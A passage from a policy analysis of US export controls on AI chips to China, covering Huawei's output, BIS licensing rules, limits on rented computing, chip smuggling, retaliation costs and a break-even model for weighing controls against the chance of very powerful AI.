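Chinese production also limits how long controls can hinder uses that have nothing to do with AGI. The table compares Huawei's output with the earlier estimates of what some of these uses need, counting an H200 as equal to an H100. It assumes that Huawei makes the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and, optimistically, 15 million in 2030.

| Use | H200s needed | Huawei's production time, 2026 | Huawei's production time, 2030 |
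|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents for 100,000 military staff | 10,000 | 4 days | 6 hours |
| A million tokens a day on each of a million suspects | 6,000 | 2.5 days | 4 hours |
| 10,000 tokens a day on every citizen | 80,000 | 5 weeks | 2 days |
| A million tokens a day on every citizen | 8 million | 9 years | 6 months |

Even if Huawei's chips perform half as well in practice as on paper, China can already supply enough of them for the first three uses by itself. It can also supply its own machines for weapons simulation, since Chinese ones were good enough years ago. The timing argument no longer applies to these uses, and controls on AI chips can at most add some cost and inconvenience. The exception is very close surveillance of the whole population, which a shortage of chips makes impractical today but probably won't by the early 2030s if Huawei does well and the state is willing to pay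 for it.

Export controls have less time to affect hacking, because by the middle of 2027 anyone may be able to download a model that hacks about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. A chip control that BIS issued this month would start to affect Chinese models at the end of 2027 at the earliest. That would be too late to delay the hacking ability that AISI has already measured, so the control could delay only later abilities. Older controls may have given defenders some of the time they have now, and large chip sales would leave them less time to prepare for the next model.

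## Which kinds of control each justification supports

The design of an export rule limits which purposes it can serve, whatever reasons officials give for it. To keep chips from a warhead laboratory, officials have to know who each buyer is. If the goal is instead to hold back China's best AI models, they have to know how many chips Chinese developers get, and can mostly ignore what each buyer promises to do with them.

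### Lists of users and bans on countries

Fairly few organisations simulate weapons, break codes or buy chips for the army, so these activities call for lists of banned users and uses. Such lists cost American companies little, but they don't always work. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that universities on the American blacklist had obtained the chips anyway. A banned organisation can also buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close that gap in 2025 by extending its lists to affiliates, but soon suspended the change for a year (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

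Justifying a ban on every Chinese buyer also requires assuming either that civilian buyers pass chips, or computing time on them, to the armed forces, or that China's total compute is itself a danger.

There is some evidence for the first. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that Huawei probably used the company Sophgo as a front to get nearly three million chips from TSMC. It also cites CSET's finding that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the PLA were civilian firms reporting no state ownership. A company that sells software to the PLA doesn't necessarily hand over its chips, but Chinese law obliges companies to assist the security services, so the PLA could probably get chips from them if it asked.

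The two premises lead to different rules. If Alibaba will lend its chips to the army, selling it 100,000 H200s is about as bad as selling it a million, because the army needs perhaps 10,000. The right limit is then close to zero. If the harm depends on how many chips China has in total, each extra chip adds a little harm, and a cap makes sense.

### The January 2026 rule

The rule that allows case-by-case review of H200 sales to China contains both kinds of restriction. To qualify for that review, a seller must certify that no military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or rent time on them. The seller must also give BIS a list of the buyer's intended remote customers from China and seven other countries.

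These conditions fit a worry about particular users, but they depend on Chinese companies to enforce them. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from IAPS, another American think tank, points out that an H200 has no kill switch. BIS could threaten to refuse future sales, but a buyer that has just received several hundred thousand chips may not need more. According to IAPS, people have described BIS's enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel", so BIS would struggle to notice a banned user logging in to a server in Hangzhou.

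The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to control what buyers make with the chips. If a buyer rents out computing, its customers may not give banned users access to models they train there, or transfer the weights to anyone not named on the licence unless BIS agrees. This addresses the best argument about the military, that the PLA gets its language models from civilian developers. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a laboratory that rents licensed H200s from publishing its weights, as many Chinese developers do. But neither condition applies to a laboratory that buys its own chips and rents none out.

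The cap on quantity has nothing to do with who the users are. For each model of chip, total sales to China may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have bought since it came out, measured in TPP. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85 per cent of them to Americans, so the limit is

0.5 × 0.85 × 2,000,000 = 850,000 H200s

Including AMD's comparable chip raises the cap to almost 900,000. The United States approved nearly that many AI chips for China in six months, so if most were H200s, the cap has hardly limited approvals so far. If officials also allowed the H100 and every other chip that qualifies, the total would be about 2.3 million H200 equivalents, more than all the compute China had at the end of 2025.

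A cap like this fits the aim of limiting China's total, but the formula is odd because it compares Chinese and American purchases of one old chip and ignores everything else either country has. If the H200 allowance stays fixed while American compute triples each year, which CNAS gives as the historical rate, the allowance falls from about 6 per cent of the American total to 2 per cent in a year. Its share falls only because American customers have moved on to better chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* warns that the same formula, applied to Nvidia's newer GB300, could allow 2.5 million of them. If it applied to every chip, China could import half as much compute as the United States bought. By the earlier delay formula, with compute growing fourfold a year, a twofold gap amounts to a delay of about two and a half months.

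The cap also doesn't limit how many chips one laboratory can have. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, had in March. Someone who shares Harithas's view that one strong laboratory is enough would also want a limit per company.

A third set of conditions protects American customers by barring sales to China that would delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both need the same scarce memory. Those B200s would have 1.7 times the combined computing power of the H200s. If memory makers can't increase their output, as the estimate assumes, each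 sale narrows the gap in computing power by adding to China's supply and delaying additions to America's.

This condition therefore fits the aim of keeping a lead in total compute, and it also helps American companies that want chips. It does not address the use of chips by a weapons laboratory. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that an official who applied the condition faithfully would block most or all sales. One of the main memory makers had already sold its entire 2026 output by January, so the officials who approved nearly 900,000 chips probably read the condition loosely. The condition will stop mattering once the shortage ends.

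BIS may approve H200 exports to a Chinese company's data centre in China, but exports to its data centre in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial. This rule also makes little sense as a military safeguard, because chips in Malaysia would be easier to inspect and harder for the PLA to take. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the rule keeps Chinese cloud companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud companies abroad, so it fits a commercial purpose better.

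### The limit on rented computing

The November 2026 rule approaches quantity differently, by limiting how much computing a data centre can supply to Chinese companies before its chip seller needs a licence. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit of 12,000,000 TPP comes to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so the limit is about 335 B200s. The table compares this limit with the earlier estimates for various uses.

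| Use | H200s or H100s |
|---|---|
| 1,000 attacks a year on weakly defended networks | 6 |
| Simulating a warhead with a billion cells in ten hours | 8 |
| A military laboratory running language models | 16 |
| Finding faces in video from 100,000 cameras | 170 |
| **Limit on rented computing** | **760** |
| Simulating a warhead with cells a tenth as wide in six days | 5,700 |
| Following a million suspects closely | 6,000 |
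| AI agents for 100,000 military staff | 10,000 |
| Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in a month | 100,000 |

Most of the narrow uses fit under the limit, but training a frontier model does not. A hacking group that rented 760 chips all year could pay for about 119,000 attacks on networks like AISI's Zero Energy. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H200s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts GPT-4 and other models of its generation at around 10²⁵ operations, which would take these chips just over a year, and 10²⁶ would take more than ten. The threshold is therefore about where it would need to be to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models abroad, which is the aim BIS gave in the rule.

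If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to cut the limit to a sixth of its previous level every year to keep a given ability out of reach.

The limit also applies per data centre, or group of linked data centres, rather than per customer. A Chinese company could rent 750 chips from each of a dozen unrelated operators and have 9,000 in total. That would work for inference but not for a large training run, so the rule is better at preventing such runs than at limiting how many AI agents Chinese companies can use.

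The Diffusion Rule's quotas had the opposite weakness. They limited each country's total to about 50,000 H100s, or twice that if its government made certain commitments to the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. CSIS says the purpose was to keep those countries at least a generation behind the frontier, then defined as 10²⁶ operations. But 50,000 H100s in one place could do that many operations in about two months, so the quota would have served its purpose only if many buyers had split the chips among them.

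That rule also had an exception that let an individual buyer in a country subject to quotas import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes the exception as covering amounts that pose no significant risk to national security. Chinese companies could not use it. But nobody worried mainly about a warhead simulation or a hacking campaign would have called 1,700 H100s harmless, so officials evidently had larger uses in mind.

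Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the November rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems can use a great many chips, so an official who wanted to limit China's total compute, or to hold back its economy, would have counted them. The exemption fits a narrower concern with advanced models. It also brings back the problem of telling uses apart, because an operator could switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. The Morrison Foerster lawyers write that the rule covers such changes of use, but enforcing it would depend on someone noticing them.

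### Inference chips, chipmaking machines and model weights

TPP measures arithmetic, so it suits rules meant to slow training, but it is a poor guide to how many agents or customers a chip can serve. A chip has to reread a model's weights for every step of a reply. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H100's memory is fast enough to do this about 48 times a second, and the H20's about 57 times, though the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. Someone who fears millions of Chinese AI agents should therefore want a limit on memory speed even for chips with low TPP, while someone who fears only a Chinese frontier model could allow many of these chips to be exported.

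The January rule caps memory speed at 6,500 gigabytes a second, well above the H200's 4,800. The November rule requires a licence only for chips in the controlled categories, so an operator could fill a data centre for Chinese customers with weaker inference cards without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* notes that the 50 per cent cap effectively rules out chips made only for China, since a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero. This cap doesn't affect cards weak enough to need no licence.

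Controls on chipmaking machines make sense only if the concern is China's total compute. A weapons laboratory that needs a thousand chips can still get them if SMIC makes one million instead of two million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US claims of jurisdiction over chipmaking machines built in other countries. Asking that much of allies is justified only by concern about how much compute China as a whole will have years from now. CFR calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output. If that is right, these controls are among the most effective ways to limit China's total compute, though they are among the least relevant to its missile programs.

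The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, by contrast, would have been useful against hacking and codebreaking, because a buyer who already has an excellent model needs only a few chips to use it. An official who cared mainly about those uses would arguably have kept the control on weights and relaxed the one on chips. BIS did the reverse in November 2026. An American developer therefore no longer needs a licence under that provision to send the weights of its best closed model abroad, but a Chinese laboratory that rents licensed H200s still faces a condition on the weights of its own models.

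The repeal may change little in practice. American developers don't normally sell the weights of their closed models, and a licence requirement doesn't stop anyone from stealing them. The control would mainly have let BIS set security conditions for foreign data centres where American companies run their models.

### Smuggling, renting and Megaspeed

A leak of a few hundred chips can defeat a ban aimed at one weapons laboratory but would make no visible difference to China's total supply. The Megaspeed case shows how large leaks can be. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it could not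 find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

If all 50,000 chips did go to China, they could have supplied three thousand laboratories with sixteen chips each. Spread across the country, they would have raised China's total of about two million chips by 2.5 per cent. By the delay formula, that would have moved Chinese developers ahead by about three days. If one laboratory that already had 100,000 chips had received all 50,000, it would have gained more than six weeks.

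There are many cases of chip smuggling. Grunewald cites people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, as saying she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. By contrast, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November, half of what Nvidia's sales figures suggest. Some of the other chips may still be in Hong Kong.

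He thinks smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, these leaks have nearly doubled it, which has reduced China's lag by up to two and a half months. That is a lot when Chinese models are only four to seven months behind. So a control on total compute can still work despite many small leaks, but the leaks have already removed much of the delay it was supposed to produce.

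A Chinese laboratory can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia and download the weights in Beijing, so for training, renting is nearly as good as owning. Hackers can rent chips too. Nuclear weapons designers and the secret police have much more reason to keep their data at home, so renting is less useful to them. Controlling rentals is therefore a good way to address concerns about Chinese frontier models but a poor way to address concerns about weapons.

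Washington can cut off access to rented chips, while a smuggled chip stays in China until it wears out. An official worried about a future war might therefore prefer that Alibaba rent chips in Johor rather than buy them in Shanghai. But the weights of any model Alibaba had already trained would stay in China.

The location of a company's headquarters matters for the same reason. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reports that Chinese companies such as Alibaba could buy servers with banned chips through subsidiaries abroad. The gap opened after the administration's changes in May 2025, although the licence requirement technically still existed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so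 the decision not to enforce that rule did not remove it. Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore, so it would not formally have counted as a Chinese buyer. Under the November rule, the headquarters of a data centre's customers count as well. If Megaspeed's chips were on average as fast as an H100, they came to about 180 times the new limit.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. BIS chose these five because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Country-wide licensing can help officials catch a shipment of 10,000 servers to an unknown firm, but they are much less likely to catch two chips in a suitcase. It therefore also helps enforce a limit on total chips more than a ban on supplying one laboratory.

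### One broad rule for several purposes

Each rule may serve more than one purpose. A country-wide ban can hinder several uses at once, and its benefits add up while companies lose the sales only once. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a ban costs 10, and that it is worth 4 for slowing hacking, 2 for making mass surveillance harder and 5 because very powerful AI might be developed. No single benefit outweighs the cost, but together they are worth 11. Different officials can then support the same ban for different reasons without any of them being confused.

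The argument works only if the ban hinders each use on the list. Weapons simulation adds almost nothing to the case for the ban, even though the rule mentions it, because Chinese computers can already run the simulations.

A broad ban is also easier to enforce in one respect, because a customs officer can see that a crate contains H200s but not what someone will compute with them. If no H200 may enter China, any H200 there is evidence of a crime. Once China has a large legal stock, two H200s at a university that does missile research are evidence only that somebody broke a promise, and the university's supplier can claim to have bought them legally. This is one reason the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that refusing to sell China any AI chips is both the simplest policy and the most effective.

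Violations that are easier to recognise are not necessarily rare, as the offers of banned Blackwell servers in China show. A broad ban raises the price of every chip, which makes smuggling more profitable, and it gives BIS many more borders and customers to watch. Chips that report their location, which Nvidia has reportedly developed, would help. They could show that a server meant for Singapore is in Shenzhen, but not who is using it over the internet.

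The purpose of the ban also affects how a government would loosen it. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese frontier model would release the weak inference cards first. Someone who fears close surveillance of the whole population, or very large numbers of AI agents, would want to keep those cards restricted and might care less about a single large training run.

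## Weighing benefits and costs when the future of AI is uncertain

A government has to decide whether to allow sales of a chip before anyone knows how powerful AI will become, or how soon. It can decide sensibly without predicting this correctly, but it needs a rough idea of how likely very powerful AI would have to be for a ban to do more good than harm.

### The break-even probability

The first section's inequality gives that figure once the strictness of the control is fixed. *N* is still the benefit from hindering near-term uses, *p* the probability that very powerful AI arrives while the control matters, and *A* the extra benefit if it does, but the cost is now *K*, because *C* has since stood for compute. The control is worth having if

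*N + p × A > K*

If *N* is larger than *K* and *A* isn't negative, the control pays for itself even at *p* = 0, and nobody needs an opinion about AGI to support it. If *N* is smaller than *K* and *A* is positive, the control pays only if

*p > (K − N) / A*

The ban in the earlier example costs 10 units and brings benefits of 6 by slowing hacking and making mass surveillance harder. If the ban would bring another 80 in the event that powerful AI arrives, it is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds (10 − 6)/80, or 5 per cent. An official who puts the chance at one in ten should support this ban, and one who puts it at one in fifty should oppose it, though both think powerful AI is unlikely. The case for a control can therefore rest on the possibility of AGI, even if AGI is unlikely.

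| Case | *N* | *K* | *A* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 6 | 10 | 80 | 5% |
| No near-term benefit | 0 | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Near-term benefit almost covers the cost | 9 | 10 | 80 | 1.25% |
| Cost doubles | 6 | 20 | 80 | 17.5% |
| Control matters a quarter as much if powerful AI comes | 6 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| Control hardly matters if powerful AI comes | 6 | 10 | 3 | Never pays |
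| Near-term benefit exceeds the cost | 12 | 10 | 80 | Always pays |

Doubling the cost more than triples the break-even probability, because near-term benefits covered most of the original cost but cover a much smaller share of the doubled cost. A careful estimate of a ban's cost may therefore be more useful than another AGI forecast for deciding whether to support the ban.

*A* is easy to overestimate because it includes only the value the ban adds by raising the chance of winning, not the full value of winning. Suppose that being first to superintelligence were worth 1,000 units to the United States. If the ban raised its chance of being first from 80 to 88 per cent, *A* would be 80. If it raised the chance only from 80 to 81 per cent, *A* would be 10 and the break-even probability would be 40 per cent. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true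 dominance in technology, which would also make *A* lower.

The relevant *p* is also smaller than the chance that powerful AI will ever arrive. Someone might think there is a 20 per cent chance that it arrives by 2031, a 30 per cent chance that it arrives from 2032 to 2036, and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives later or never. A new control on chipmaking machines takes about five years to affect AI and might stop mattering once China makes good machines of its own, so perhaps only the 30 per cent for 2032 to 2036 would count.

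Forecasts of *p* vary widely. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if scaling laws continue to hold, while other researchers are more sceptical. With a break-even probability of 5 per cent, an official could justify the controls without settling that dispute, because a one-in-ten chance that the laboratory leaders are right would be enough.

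A government could also blacklist military buyers instead of imposing a ban. Suppose the blacklist has an *N* of 5, a *K* of 1 and an *A* of 5. Moving from the blacklist to the ban then adds 1 to *N*, 9 to *K* and 75 to *A*, and is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds (9 − 1)/75, or about 11 per cent. An official who puts *p* at 8 per cent would therefore be right to prefer the ban to free sale, but the blacklist to the ban.

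### Lost sales

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum, modelled what would happen if American companies lost the whole Chinese chip market. *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that these companies would lose about $77 billion of revenue in the first year, spend $14 billion less on research, and support over 80,000 fewer jobs. The research figure assumes that companies always spend 17.7 per cent of revenue on research, so it is not separate evidence from the revenue figure.

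Critics of chip controls should be careful when citing ITIF's $77 billion estimate, because it covers every kind of chip, including memory and the sensors in cars. Only $26 billion of it comes from logic chips, the category that includes AI processors. ITIF also started from sales in 2024, when the United States had already barred its best AI chips from China. The estimate therefore leaves out sales already lost to the present controls and measures the cost of going much further.

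The evidence on blacklists is better. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to its lists and a database of companies' customers to identify the American suppliers affected. It compares them with similar suppliers in the same industry. The affected suppliers' shares had an abnormal return of −2.5 per cent, a loss of $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in all. Their revenue, profitability and employment also declined, and in the following three years they did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

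The $130 billion is a one-off fall in share values, which reflect investors' expectations of profits over many years, so it isn't comparable with ITIF's yearly revenue figure. The lists also include Huawei and SMIC, which were large customers. A list of nuclear weapons laboratories would cost far less, but the study shows that a blacklist is cheap only if its buyers are small. A narrow rule can also have some of the cost of a broad one, since suppliers dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably for fear that those customers would pass the goods on.

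Nvidia's position in 2026 is different because it has plenty of other customers. Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by 103 per cent. A year of licensed H200 sales to China at that quarter's rate would bring in nearly $10 billion, of which the US government could collect about $2.4 billion through the 25 per cent tariff. But those shipments have stopped, and Reuters reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. Unless they resume, a ban on the H200 would cost Nvidia almost nothing in sales.

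Suppose the shipments resumed and a ban had a net cost, *K* − *N*, of $10 billion a year. With *p* at 5 per cent, *A* would have to exceed $200 billion a year for the ban to be worthwhile, which is less than 1 per cent of American economic output. Someone who takes powerful AI at all seriously will consider that a low threshold, and lost revenue alone is unlikely to change their mind.

### Retaliation and allies

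China's response could cost more than the lost sales. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo, who leads on China and technology policy at a consultancy, argues that American chip controls pushed Beijing into building its own system of export controls on critical minerals and rare earths, the metals in many strong magnets. He expects replacing part of China's supply to take many years and ultimately hundreds of billions of dollars. He also complains that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rule. Crosignani and colleagues likewise found no systematic evidence comparing the economic losses with the security gains.

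The dates support part of his account. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking machines. China's first licensing rules for rare earths, in April 2025, came two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, so chip controls were probably not the main trigger. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its blacklists to affiliates, China greatly widened the rare-earth rules and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

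China suspended the October measures after a summit in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January. A week later, BIS issued its rule on remote access just as Trump was leaving to meet Xi Jinping (The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026). Beijing did not retaliate at once, and it extended a separate suspension of export restrictions on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). But both extensions last only two months, so China can easily reconsider.

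Triolo writes that every American missile guidance system contains rare-earth magnets, and he thinks China is unlikely ever to license them for military use. Chip controls meant to slow the PLA could therefore also slow American missile production. But the United States would be wise to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths whatever it did about chips, so the expense of doing so is not entirely due to chip controls.

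Suppose that losing Chinese minerals would cost $300 billion, and that a chip ban, by provoking retaliation, raised the chance of losing them in a given year by ten percentage points. The expected cost of retaliation would be $30 billion a year, three times the lost sales. With *p* still at 5 per cent, *A* would have to exceed ($10 billion + $30 billion)/0.05, or $800 billion a year. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show why an estimate of *K* that counts only Nvidia's revenue may be several times too low.

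Allies bear some of the cost too. Triolo says the controls have kept the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix from expanding their memory factories in China during a worldwide shortage. Controls can also cause friction with allies by making their companies richer at first. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers outside the United States earned more from blacklisted Chinese firms after American companies had to stop selling to them. The United States then has to ask the Dutch or the Japanese to give up sales they gained because of its own rules.

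Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, has warned that the November rule will reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centres, especially Malaysia's (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Companies with American headquarters don't need the new licence for these countries, though Morrison Foerster notes that their suppliers must report the transactions. A Malaysian operator may therefore have to wait for permission to buy chips that a nearby American competitor can buy without it. This exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage, although they may well be easier to police.

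A less tangible cost of export controls is that they weaken a country's incentive to keep the peace. Governments have mostly reserved severe trade restrictions for countries such as Russia, so avoiding them is one reason not to attack a neighbour. A country that already faces some of these restrictions has less to lose by attacking. The effect on China is probably small as long as it can still trade in nearly everything else.

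### Eight futures

In 2022, Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead. After leaving office, he wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for Foreign Affairs with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government. They asked how to make policy without betting on a single forecast, and posed three questions. Will AI advance to superintelligence, or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven and limited for a long time? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to build the best models, or concentrating on using AI and imitating American advances?

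Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible futures, which Sullivan and Feldman call "worlds" and number. They discuss chip controls directly for only four of these worlds. For the other four, the table gives their most closely related advice.

| World | AI | Catching up | China | Advice bearing on chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them |
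| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect compute and model weights, and use the lead to slow down for safety |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Controls can buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to block others or to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Controls still help, but must not hinder sales of American AI abroad |
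| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Welcome partners, but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Controls help less and could even do harm |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Concentrate on spreading American and allied systems |

World 5 is important because it gives a reason to support controls without believing in superintelligence. AI reaches a limit there, but a country that falls behind finds it hard to catch up, so slowing China still has value. In World 3, superintelligence is possible, but controls may be nearly useless because China has its own chips.

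A smaller version with invented numbers shows how the first two questions interact. The table gives the total benefit of a ban that costs 10 units.

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 90 | 15 |
| Bounded AI | 14 | 3 |

Someone who is certain that superintelligence won't come should still support this ban if they think there is more than a 64 per cent chance that catching up is hard. Someone who is certain that catching up is easy should support it only if they think superintelligence is more than 58 per cent likely. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that catching up is hard should support it if they think superintelligence is more than about 3.4 per cent likely. Two people who think superintelligence is equally likely can therefore disagree about the ban because they disagree about how hard it is to catch up.

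The value of the controls also depends on why catching up is hard. If China is behind because it lacks chips, the controls are helping to keep it behind. If it lacks know-how or unusual data, it would lag even if chips were sold freely, and the controls add less. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that tightening or loosening controls can change how hard catching up is. An official therefore can't first find out how hard it is and then choose the policy to match, because the policy affects the difficulty.

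Their own method is to choose the most likely world, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous ones. They also advise asking which policies a government could reverse if its forecast turned out wrong. A ban looks better than a sale by this standard, because Washington can lift a ban but can't recall chips already sold to China. But lifting a ban won't necessarily bring back a Chinese company that has spent two years rewriting its software for Huawei's chips.

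### The Brookings argument

Sullivan had called the decision to allow H200 sales "nuts". A month after the Foreign Affairs article, the Brookings Institution's *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) used the article's framework to argue that the decision might be right. It said that the critics' case depended on superintelligence being close, and that superintelligence no longer looked close. In its view, the strictest controls made sense only if a few years' delay would let American companies reach superintelligence first. Otherwise, it argued, the United States was giving up the top end of the world's biggest chip market and letting Chinese chips replace its own.

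Brookings argued that progress had slowed because scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on selected tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. It expected progress to come from useful applications, such as coding tools. Brookings also said the leading models were increasingly hard to tell apart, and cited Zhipu's GLM-5 as a Chinese model with similar coding ability that relied entirely on Chinese chips.

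Results later in 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of the Zero Energy test network and the weaknesses that models found in encryption, have made the claim of a plateau outdated. These results do not prove that superintelligence is imminent. But with the starting values above, the Brookings conclusion holds only if *p* is below 5 per cent, and a value that low has become hard to justify.

A narrower claim in the article has held up better. Brookings doubted that developers would reach superintelligence just by making models, data and training runs bigger. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models needed fairly small training runs supports that doubt. The disclosure is also a reason to lower *A*, but only somewhat, because research and inference still need many chips.

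Even if superintelligence were far off, looser controls wouldn't follow, because Sullivan and Feldman wrote that controls would "remain valuable" in World 5. Brookings also presents difficulty of imitation as a feature of a world with superintelligence, but the original article treats it as a separate question, and bounded AI can be hard to copy too.

Brookings could repair the argument by relying on its other evidence. If Chinese developers can match American models within months, and on Chinese chips, catching up is easy and the world resembles World 7, where controls offer less. The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in hacking suggests this, as does the spread of distillation. But reports conflict about which chips Chinese developers used to train their models, and AISI made its comparison before the latest American models appeared. Because the repaired argument depends on how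 quickly China can copy, someone who expects superintelligence could accept much of it.

The benefits that Brookings expected from looser controls have been disappointing as well, since Beijing kept most of the approved chips out.

### When expecting powerful AI counts against controls

So far a higher *p* has strengthened the case for controls, because *A* was positive. If controls would make the arrival of powerful AI more dangerous, *A* is negative and a higher *p* weakens the case. Suppose *N* is 12, *K* is 10 and *A* is −40. The ban is worthwhile only if *p* is below (12 − 10)/40, or 5 per cent. With these values, a sceptic about AGI should support the ban because of hacking, but someone who thinks powerful AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in time should oppose it.

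Beijing might spend less on frontier models if it thought imitation was good enough. But Chinese leaders can see from strict American controls that Washington considers these models decisive, which could persuade them to race. In Sullivan and Feldman's terms, the United States would then have moved from World 2, where it has time to be careful, into World 1, where China is racing. They think China would start racing "overnight" anyway if the United States reached superintelligence first, so controls might only make the race start sooner. However, an earlier race would fall in the years when developers most need time for safety work.

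Export controls might also make cooperation between the United States and China harder. People who want an international pause on AI development argue that, if superintelligence is close, an agreement between the two countries matters more than any advantage gained from chips. On this view, controls make Chinese leaders more suspicious and less willing to negotiate. They may also make the American side less willing, because China is unlikely to sign a treaty that keeps it permanently behind, and an agreement on equal terms would require the United States to give up a larger lead. Triolo adds that controls that seem designed to slow China's economy strengthen the hardliners in Beijing, and that narrowing the controls could make China more willing to discuss AI governance.

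The most serious danger is war. The newsletter Nonzero argues that the side losing an AI race might resort to extreme measures to escape subjugation. Chinese leaders can already read about such a threat in Sullivan and Feldman, who write that a United States with superintelligence would have to decide whether to stop others from getting it. TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be an obvious target for a government desperate to end the American lead.

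This risk comes from fear of an imminent American superintelligence, so it belongs in *A*. The earlier worry, that China will have less to lose from a war once it no longer relies on Taiwanese chips, belongs in *K* because it applies whether or not powerful AI arrives. Suppose a war would do 5,000 units of harm and the ban made it half a percentage point more likely if powerful AI were near. *A* would fall by 25, from 80 to 55, and the break-even probability would rise from 5 to about 7 per cent. If the increase were two percentage points, *A* would fall to −20, and expecting powerful AI would become a reason to oppose the ban.

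Nonzero also questions whether American dominance would be good for the rest of the world. It lists American attacks on other countries from Grenada in 1983 to Venezuela in 2026, and notes that China last invaded a sovereign state, Vietnam, in 1979. This comparison leaves out how each government treats its own citizens, which is much of what people fear about Chinese dominance. But a reader in Brazil or India may reasonably value an American lead less than a reader in Washington does, and so assign a smaller *A* from the same facts.

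### A lead as time for caution

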